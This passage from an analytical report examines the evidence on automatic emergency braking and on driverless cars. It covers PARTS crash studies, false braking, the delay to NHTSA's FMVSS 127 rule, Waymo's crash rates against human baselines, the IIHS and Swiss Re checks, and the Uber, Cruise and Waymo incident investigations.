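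PARTS knew which equipment each car was built with, but not whether emergency braking was on at the time of the crash. Drivers can switch some systems off, and so can developers, as Uber did on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The 49% therefore probably understates the effect of emergency braking when it is on. It is still the more useful number for a claim about total risk, because it reflects the protection lost when drivers find the function annoying and switch it off.

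### False braking distorts the control

A car that brakes hard for a shadow is likely to get hit from behind. PARTS uses exactly that crash as its control.

This does more than leave the induced harm out. Extra crashes from behind make it look as if the equipped cars had driven further, and so as if they had run into the car ahead less often for the distance. The harm enters the calculation as a benefit. To see how much this could matter, take cars that would run into the car ahead 100 times without emergency braking and get hit from behind 100 times. Each row below would produce the same published reduction of 49%:

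| Hit from behind, with the function | Ran into the car ahead, with the function | Both together (200 without) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46 | 136 |
| 100 | 51 | 151 |
| 110 | 56 | 166 |
| 132 | 67 | 199 |

In the last row the function achieves almost nothing overall, and the control-crash method can't tell that row from the others.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used the actual distance driven by individual cars in two vehicle segments, one of them small SUVs. The mileage readings came from dealers' records and from data that the cars transmitted. Per mile, cars with emergency braking were hit from behind no more often than cars without it, and in some comparisons less often. This rules out a result like the one in the last row for those vehicles and supports the choice of control.

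False braking could still cause some crashes even if cars with and without emergency braking get hit equally often. If owners of equipped cars would otherwise get hit 5% less often, perhaps because they brake more smoothly, false braking could cancel that difference. But a 5% error would only lower the 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes to about 46%, so the conclusion that emergency braking prevents many more of these crashes than it causes is fairly safe.

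The pedestrian estimate has no such margin, because it uses the same control. If pedestrian braking led to 10% more crashes from behind, the whole 9% reduction would be an illusion. (Some cars in the comparison group had ordinary emergency braking and would brake falsely as well, which makes a gap that large less likely.)

Insurance data mostly omit the harm that automatic braking causes. PARTS cites a finding by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body, that some driver assistance functions cut bodily injury liability claims by up to 24%. These claims cover injuries for which the insured driver is liable. When a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the driver behind usually has to pay, so the claim is made on the policy for that driver's car, not the one that braked.

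An estimate that included the harm would count all crashes per mile driven, regardless of which car hit which or who was to blame. That would include crashes caused by changes in driver behaviour. For example, a driver who trusts the brakes and looks at a phone may run a red light and crash, which is not a type of crash PARTS studied. The count would still miss people hurt by the braking itself when there was no collision for police to report.

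### Complaints and investigations

When a car brakes for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking. According to Automotive Fleet, NHTSA investigated complaints about it in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, a group of some 400,000 cars. Drivers have also complained about phantom braking in Honda Accords and CR-Vs from 2017 to 2019 and the Mazda3 from 2019 and 2020.

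The 400,000 figure is the number of Teslas that might have the fault, and doesn't measure how often they braked needlessly. Recall figures have the same limitation, since a recall covers every car with the suspect part or software. Complaints can't be converted into a rate without knowing what share of drivers complain. If each of those Teslas covered 12,000 miles a year and braked needlessly once every 100,000 miles, there would be 48,000 such events a year. If one driver in 100 complained, NHTSA would receive 480 reports. It would receive the same number if the events were ten times rarer and one driver in ten complained.

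The Tesla complaints also concern Autopilot, which controls the car's speed in normal driving. A driver who feels the car slow sharply can't easily tell whether emergency braking or Autopilot caused it, and only the first belongs in an assessment of emergency braking.

Complaints are still useful because, unlike the PARTS results, they identify particular models. The carmakers agreed to share data on condition that no company could be identified, so each vehicle segment had to combine data from at least three companies. A single model that often braked for no reason would barely affect the average. Tesla was not among the nine companies that supplied data, so the estimates do not include its cars.

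### The American rule and its delay

In May 2024 NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a safety standard for automatic emergency braking. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024) requires all new light vehicles to have a collision warning and emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians. The braking must work at up to 90 mph when there is a vehicle ahead and, according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), at up to 45 mph for pedestrians. Cars must avoid contact altogether in a series of track tests.

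The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule, arguing that the new systems would cause more rear-end collisions. A regulatory freeze under the Trump administration added to the uncertainty, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move major carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. In the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

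The 49% reduction doesn't settle this dispute, because it is measured against cars with no emergency braking, and nearly all new American cars already have it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that 20 manufacturers had completed a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The rule adds better performance, so its benefit is the additional harm that better systems would prevent.

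The carmakers' warning about rear-end collisions is plausible, because the rule covers speeds at which braking has to begin early. PARTS's reassuring mileage results come from systems that manufacturers tuned as they liked, and a system tuned to pass harder tests may brake falsely more often. But the carmakers also need to support their argument with a figure that includes the crashes earlier braking would prevent.

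### What track tests can show about false braking

NHTSA's rule includes two tests for false activation, in which the car must not brake hard. In one, it drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in the road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars.

Track tests provide some evidence about failures to brake when needed. PARTS compared crash records with the results of NHTSA's consumer tests, including one in which a car travelling at 45 mph approaches another travelling at 20 mph. Emergency braking reduced real crashes less in models that failed than it did overall. There is no similar check on the false-activation tests.

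A few test runs can catch a serious false-braking fault. A car that brakes for half of all steel plates has only about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten runs. But if a car passes all ten, testers can be 95% confident only that it brakes for fewer than about 26% of them. Testers also don't learn how the car responds to shadows, bridges, drifting steam or a poster of a pedestrian on the back of a bus. A carmaker that knows the two test scenes can also make sure its software handles them without changing how it behaves anywhere else.

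How rare false braking has to be depends on how often it causes a crash. In a hypothetical example, a million cars without emergency braking would run into the car ahead 5,000 times a year, and the function prevents 49% of those crashes, or 2,450. If one in 1,000 instances of false braking leads to a crash from behind, the function would cause as many crashes as it prevents at 2.45 million instances a year, or about one per car every five months. At one per car every ten years, it would cause 100 crashes a year and prevent 2,450.

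Carmakers could demonstrate the lower rate on ordinary roads. For a car driven 12,000 miles a year, one needless stop in ten years is one per 120,000 miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 360,000 miles without a needless stop, which a hundred cars in normal use would cover in under four months. Someone would have to review every activation and repeat the test after each software update, but the results would give NHTSA the data on false braking that it has asked for.

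## Crash records of driverless cars

Unlike emergency braking, which assists a driver, a driverless car replaces the driver, so its baseline is the crash record of human drivers. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the largest public record and, unlike its competitors, regularly publishes how far its cars drive.

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The published percentages and differences imply these counts:

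| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance has little effect on the first figure. If the human baseline is exact, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction, based on 183 crashes, is about 79% to 85%. The interval for serious injuries, based on only three crashes, is about 85% to 99%. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found similar reductions over the first 127 million miles: 82% for injuries (77% to 88%), 86% for airbag deployments (80% to 93%) and 90% for serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

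The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes, main types | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
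| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. A driverless car can keep its distance from the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the car behind hits it.

### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Crashes are recorded differently for driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules made operators of driverless cars report almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such minor collisions. Waymo therefore compares only outcomes that are recorded in much the same way for both, such as an airbag going off. For serious injuries, it requests the police reports on its own crashes, because the human figures use the police officer's classification.

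Waymo takes human drivers' crashes from state police records for the counties where it operates, and their mileage from state traffic data. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two of the vehicles whose miles are in the total. Counting crashes instead would nearly halve the baseline. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

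Waymo then divides the police count of injury crashes by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police. It does not adjust the counts for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it lacks a good estimate for them. This probably makes those two comparisons less favorable to Waymo. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo concedes that the true share may differ between cities.

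Finally, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, because taxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more. It divides each city into cells of about half a square mile, calculates the human crash rate in each, and weights each rate by the miles its own cars drove there.

The data page does not adjust for time of day, because the public traffic counts are annual averages. Scanlon and colleagues made this adjustment using commercial traffic data. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 5 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Waymo's share of miles driven overnight is four times that of human drivers, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population, depending on the outcome.

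### What each choice does to the result

A small calculation shows how much these corrections matter. In release notes for the data page, Waymo (2025) lists human injury crash rates before and after weighting by place, for the cities it served in July 2024. The table compares them with Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles:

| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided over 271 million miles |
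|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports only | 2.02 | 67% | 370 |
| Plus unreported crashes | 2.97 | 77% | 620 |
| Plus weighting by place | 3.84 | 83% | 860 |
| Plus weighting by hour and weekday | 4.2 to 5.1 | 84% to 87% | 950 to 1,200 |

The reduction is large in every row, but the highest estimate of crashes avoided is more than three times the lowest. Waymo (2026) treated one such estimate as a minimum when it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. The true number could be higher because an injury crash can hurt several people, but a lower baseline would make the estimate much lower.

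San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the crashes Waymo is supposed to have avoided, because the human baseline is much higher there. Waymo's own injury rate differs little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. With the Los Angeles baseline of 2.49, the reduction in San Francisco would be 73% instead of 90%.

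### A recount by insurers' researchers

The best independent check comes from IIHS. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by reading the descriptions of driverless crashes and removing those that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of adding estimated crashes to the human total.

Three researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened on private property, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. At least two of the researchers had to agree on each incident, or all three discussed it. They judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no driver. Over the same period, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles, and people in the same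 urban areas drove 222 billion miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate divided by human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a known injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Hit at an angle or side-on | 23 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
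| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

(The rows for running into a vehicle and being hit from behind cover two-vehicle crashes only.)

Driverless cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. There is no sign here of the increase in such crashes that a cautious car might cause by braking early.

The weak point is the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. They were sure about only 25 of Waymo's 64 crashes and included the other 39 to be conservative. If they had counted only the 25, the reduction would be 88% rather than 68%. The reduction would disappear only if they had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they judged too minor. That seems unlikely, since the police were involved in only 16% of all the incidents they rejected.

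IIHS and Waymo find similar overall reductions in injury crashes (81% and 82%), but from very different human baselines. In San Francisco, the IIHS study (Teoh and colleagues) puts the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The IIHS baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding places, and it isn't weighted by neighbourhood or adjusted for unreported crashes. IIHS also leaves out some Waymo crashes in which a person complained of pain but left the scene. Comparing Waymo's broader count of its own crashes with the lower IIHS baseline, the combination least favourable to Waymo, still gives 47% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

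The evidence on cyclists is weaker. Waymo's page lists 9 cyclist crashes over 271 million miles, 86% fewer than the 65 it gives for human drivers. At IIHS's human rate of 0.05 cyclist crashes per million miles, people would have had about 14, making the reduction about a third, which could be chance. Waymo's baseline is probably fairer, since its cars drive where more people cycle, but the 86% depends heavily on it.

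Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo but used data it provided. Waymo filed the crash reports, as the law requires, and supplied the mileage voluntarily. Overstating the mileage would lower the calculated crash rate, but the mileage would have to be about three times too high to account for the whole difference.

### Insurance claims

People who claim against Waymo's insurance have a strong reason to report a crash, so claims provide a check that doesn't depend on the company's own reporting. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. Both count third-party liability claims and compare them with claims against human drivers from matching postal areas.

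The first study covered 3.8 million miles. Claims for property damage were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no claims for bodily injury. The second covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, gives its results:

| Human drivers compared | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
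|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 92% |
| In the newest cars (model years 2018 to 2021) | 86% | 90% |

Waymo runs new cars with good brakes and airbags, while many people drive old ones. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, considers it unfair to compare the two. The second row therefore shows only the newest human-driven cars. These had fewer claims than human-driven cars overall, by about 14% for property damage and 20% for injuries (calculated from rounded percentages), which explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

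As with emergency braking, liability claims mostly leave out crashes in which a car stops for no good reason and is hit from behind, though the police-based comparisons include them. Waymo's staff took part in both studies, so only the claims come from outside the company.

### Why deaths remain an open question

At a US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of human driving would cause about 3.3 deaths. If Waymo were only as safe as that average, it would still have about a 4% chance of driving that distance without a death, and a 16% chance of having at most one. Zero deaths would therefore barely meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one death would be enough to miss it.

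The national average is also a poor baseline. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo, and the rate on surface streets is 2.3 times that on freeways. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, 2.2 vehicles were in a fatal crash per 100 million miles off the freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. (This counts vehicles rather than deaths, so a two-car crash with one death counts twice.)

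Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any company's driverless or test cars from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars drove 50 million driverless miles in that period. Over the same distance, average human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes and would have a one in three chance of having none.

For the period since then, Waymo does not report deaths separately. Its category of serious injury or death contains three crashes up to June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. A recent crash might be missing, because Waymo marks the outcome as unknown until it gets the police report. Waymo includes all crashes regardless of fault, which it calls a legal question. Someone killed when a speeding driver hits a stopped Waymo therefore counts the same as someone run over by a Waymo. This is right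 for measuring total risk, but with so few cases, readers can infer little from the number alone about how dangerous the software is.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replayed them in simulation with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the harm the software would prevent, but they can't show deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because every case began as a crash between human drivers.

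The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove it, since a rare fault at high speed could kill people without adding much to the injury count.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses which measures to publish and has changed them. In June 2025 it dropped police-reported crashes from the main page, explaining that California's records miss many crashes that cause only property damage. The figures are still in the downloadable data, which outsiders can also use to match every crash to a federal report. Some changes were unfavorable to Waymo. In October 2024, after two outside readers had examined the data, it began to count injuries of unknown severity. The same update introduced the weighting by place, which raised the human baseline for injuries by 29%. The IIHS study uses the measure that Waymo dropped and finds a smaller but still large reduction of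 68%.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, which is a more serious gap. If a Waymo stops in a traffic lane and a driver swerves round it and hits somebody else, Waymo excludes the crash because police databases wouldn't list an untouched human-driven car either. Excluding such crashes is fair only if driverless cars and people cause them equally often, and nobody has shown that they do. Koopman also lists hazards that may not end in a crash, such as blocking a fire engine or driving past a stopped school bus.

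Another objection is that the software keeps changing, so past miles may not reflect how the current car drives. Waymo replies that research on other safety functions also pools versions, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it. The record has been stable so far, with injury crashes 80% below the human rate over the first 7.1 million miles, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and 82% below at 271 million miles. But a pooled figure would hide a bad update. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 17 million a month. If an update had doubled the injury rate in June, there would have been about 11 extra injury crashes, and the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. Monthly figures would show such an increase much more clearly.

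Waymo's driving conditions are riskier in some ways and easier in others. It works more at night and in dense districts, which are riskier, and Scanlon and colleagues allow for both. But its cities have hardly any snow. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. (Police had not recorded the limit for almost a quarter of the human ones.) Crashes on slower roads would be milder whoever was driving. Weighting by half-mile cells removes some of this difference, but a fast road and a quiet side street can lie in the same cell. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are there.

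Waymo's cars can contact remote staff for help in confusing situations, so their crash record doesn't reflect the software alone. Waymo says that this help has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found its programme in line with good practice. Total risk depends on both the car and its staff, so they should be measured together. The crash record would be weaker evidence, though, if Waymo gave each staff member many more cars to look after.

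Many of the cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when somebody was on board. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, injury crashes would have fallen by about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%.

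Empty miles also matter because they add traffic. If a Waymo drives two miles for every mile it carries a passenger, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger are 0.36 of the human rate per mile driven, rather than 0.18. Total injuries could rise only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each mile of human driving.

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo argues that this average is the right baseline for measuring its effect on present traffic. Teoh and colleagues agree that it is an important baseline, but add that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A baseline of sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

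### Other operators

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Every operator has to report crashes to the federal government, but no national rule requires any of them to report mileage, and the others publish little or none. Their crash reports show only what kinds of crash they have:

| Company | Incidents studied, 2021–2024 | Reportable or possibly reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 18% |
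| Cruise | 141 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 19% |

(These include test drives with a person on board.)

Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, was not necessarily twice as dangerous as Waymo, because the share of crashes that are serious also rises when a company has fewer minor ones. If a company had 10 serious crashes and 90 scrapes, preventing 60 of the scrapes would raise its serious share from 10% to 25% without making anyone worse off. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes for all operators and acknowledges the same limitation.

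There is some evidence on Cruise's crash rate, because a California regulator collected mileage from companies operating there. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used that mileage to compare crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was below that of human drivers, while Cruise's was significantly above it. The distances were short, about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and the counts included minor crashes. Even so, the rates differed this much between two companies running similar services in the same city, so Waymo's record can't support a claim about any other company's cars.

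Tesla publishes its own safety statistics, but CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) calls them largely useless because they give little detail and compare broad totals with an overly general baseline.

Teoh and colleagues propose that the government require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, separately for cars with and without a driver. They also want one definitive record per crash, standard injury categories, and an end to companies blacking out a report's entire description. The three researchers had to work through the descriptions of 977 incidents by hand, and they don't expect this method to keep up as fleets grow. With monthly mileage, a regulator could calculate each company's crash rate and notice when it changed, without waiting for the company to publish one.

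## What accident investigations show about added hazards

Crash rates can show that a company's cars have become more dangerous, but not why. Finding the cause requires investigating individual accidents. A single accident is almost useless for estimating how often something happens, but investigating it can reveal the chain of events that led to an injury and show that a safety case left out a hazard or relied on a false assumption.

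### Uber, 2018: holding back the brakes to avoid false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and a test driver sat behind the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own recordings:

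| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | A vehicle or an unknown object by turns, standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | A bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object, standing partly in the car's lane |
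| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. So it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the road, and didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

At that point the system suppressed its own braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard or very sudden braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, although the system did not warn her that the pause had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It did not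 brake hard to soften the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The prediction error mattered more than the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Full permitted braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 46 metres away and needed about 42 to stop within Uber's limits, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop.

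The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both were off while Uber's system drove. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said Volvo's braking was made for a human driver and they could not yet build their own system on top of it, so false alarms were not the reason. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

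Detailed recordings made it possible to apply the with-and-without comparison from the TCAS studies to one real accident. However, Volvo was testing its own product, and 20 versions of one demand can't show how often the two systems would have interfered in ordinary driving. The NTSB concluded more modestly that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

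The "harm prevented" branch of the argument tree failed. To reduce false activations, Uber accepted more missed demands and relied on the test driver to catch them. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the habit of trusting a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), and it rarely checked the recordings of its drivers.

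The Uber investigation exposed a false assumption about the back-up. The system's failure to act when needed was not a new hazard, because Uber knew that an experimental system would sometimes fail. The baseline was also wrong, since the fair comparison was with an ordinary Volvo that had its factory braking on.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften an impact. It also left Volvo's system on. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Passing a replay of the crash is a minimum, because the engineers already knew what the software should have done. Earlier braking could also bring back the false alarms that the pause was meant to prevent, and only driving on ordinary roads would show whether it did.

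### Cruise, 2023: a safety response that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises the findings of Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Before the first collision, the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. It then hit her but misclassified the impact as a side-on collision, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

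A self-driving car hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over, Fortune (2024) reports. She survived with severe injuries. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong.

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may get hit from behind. But no single response is safe after every collision, so the car must identify what kind of collision it has had. In its recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as an attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was the wrong response.

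The induced harm branch failed here. Whether the first impact counts as unresolved risk depends on whether a human driver in the same place would also have hit her. The dragging is easier to classify. According to IoT World Today, Exponent compared the car with an alert and attentive driver, who would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

Crash statistics could not have revealed this hazard, because they would list the case as one injury crash that another driver started. The entry also depends on what the company reports. Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents that Fortune cites. An analyst with only that account would have attributed the whole injury to the Nissan. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason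 the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

The Cruise investigation was also less independent than the NTSB's. Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis and for a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Both reports excluded Cruise's safety engineering practices, so they explain why the car moved but not whether Cruise's engineers had overlooked the possibility of a person under the car or had considered it and judged it too rare to matter.

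### Waymo, 2026: freeways and closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with NHTSA, describes the incidents that followed. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

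Waymo said its cars entered construction zones in May because the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, as in Cruise's pull-over, the car's response to one danger took it into another. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June.

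The remedy did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. In a later filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo counted eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November. It updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next day another Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

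The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the repeated entries posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers, vehicles and equipment were present (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It said that freeway testing with trained specialists would continue (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*).

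On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The company called such recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety. The second recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer.

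| Recall, 2026 | Cars | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | May slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April; software still in development when filed |
| June | 3,871 | May drive at speed into freeway construction zones | Software, 16 to 29 June |
| November | 4,488 | May enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | No freeway driving; software in development |
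| November | 4,488 | May respond wrongly to hand signals at junctions | Software, complete by 6 November |

(The flood details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and from NHTSA's reply to it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that a single incident prompted that recall.)

On the freeways, the operating domain was the branch that failed. Waymo had extended its service to roads where it had published no comparison with human drivers, and those roads contained a situation that its software handled badly. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, so the problem did not show up in the crash record. Eleven harmless closed-lane entries are weak reassurance, because they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in four such entries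 would injure somebody.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers also misread road closures, but their mistakes vary from driver to driver. Waymo's cars all run the same software, and the company said in its June filing that 100% of the affected cars had the defect. If one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive is likely to misread it too, as the seven entries on 18 May suggest.

The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three dates. If every Waymo that passes a confusing closure enters it, the number of entries depends on how many Waymos were on that road, and the 13 entries may be closer to three independent failures. A better measure would be the share of encountered closures that at least one car enters.

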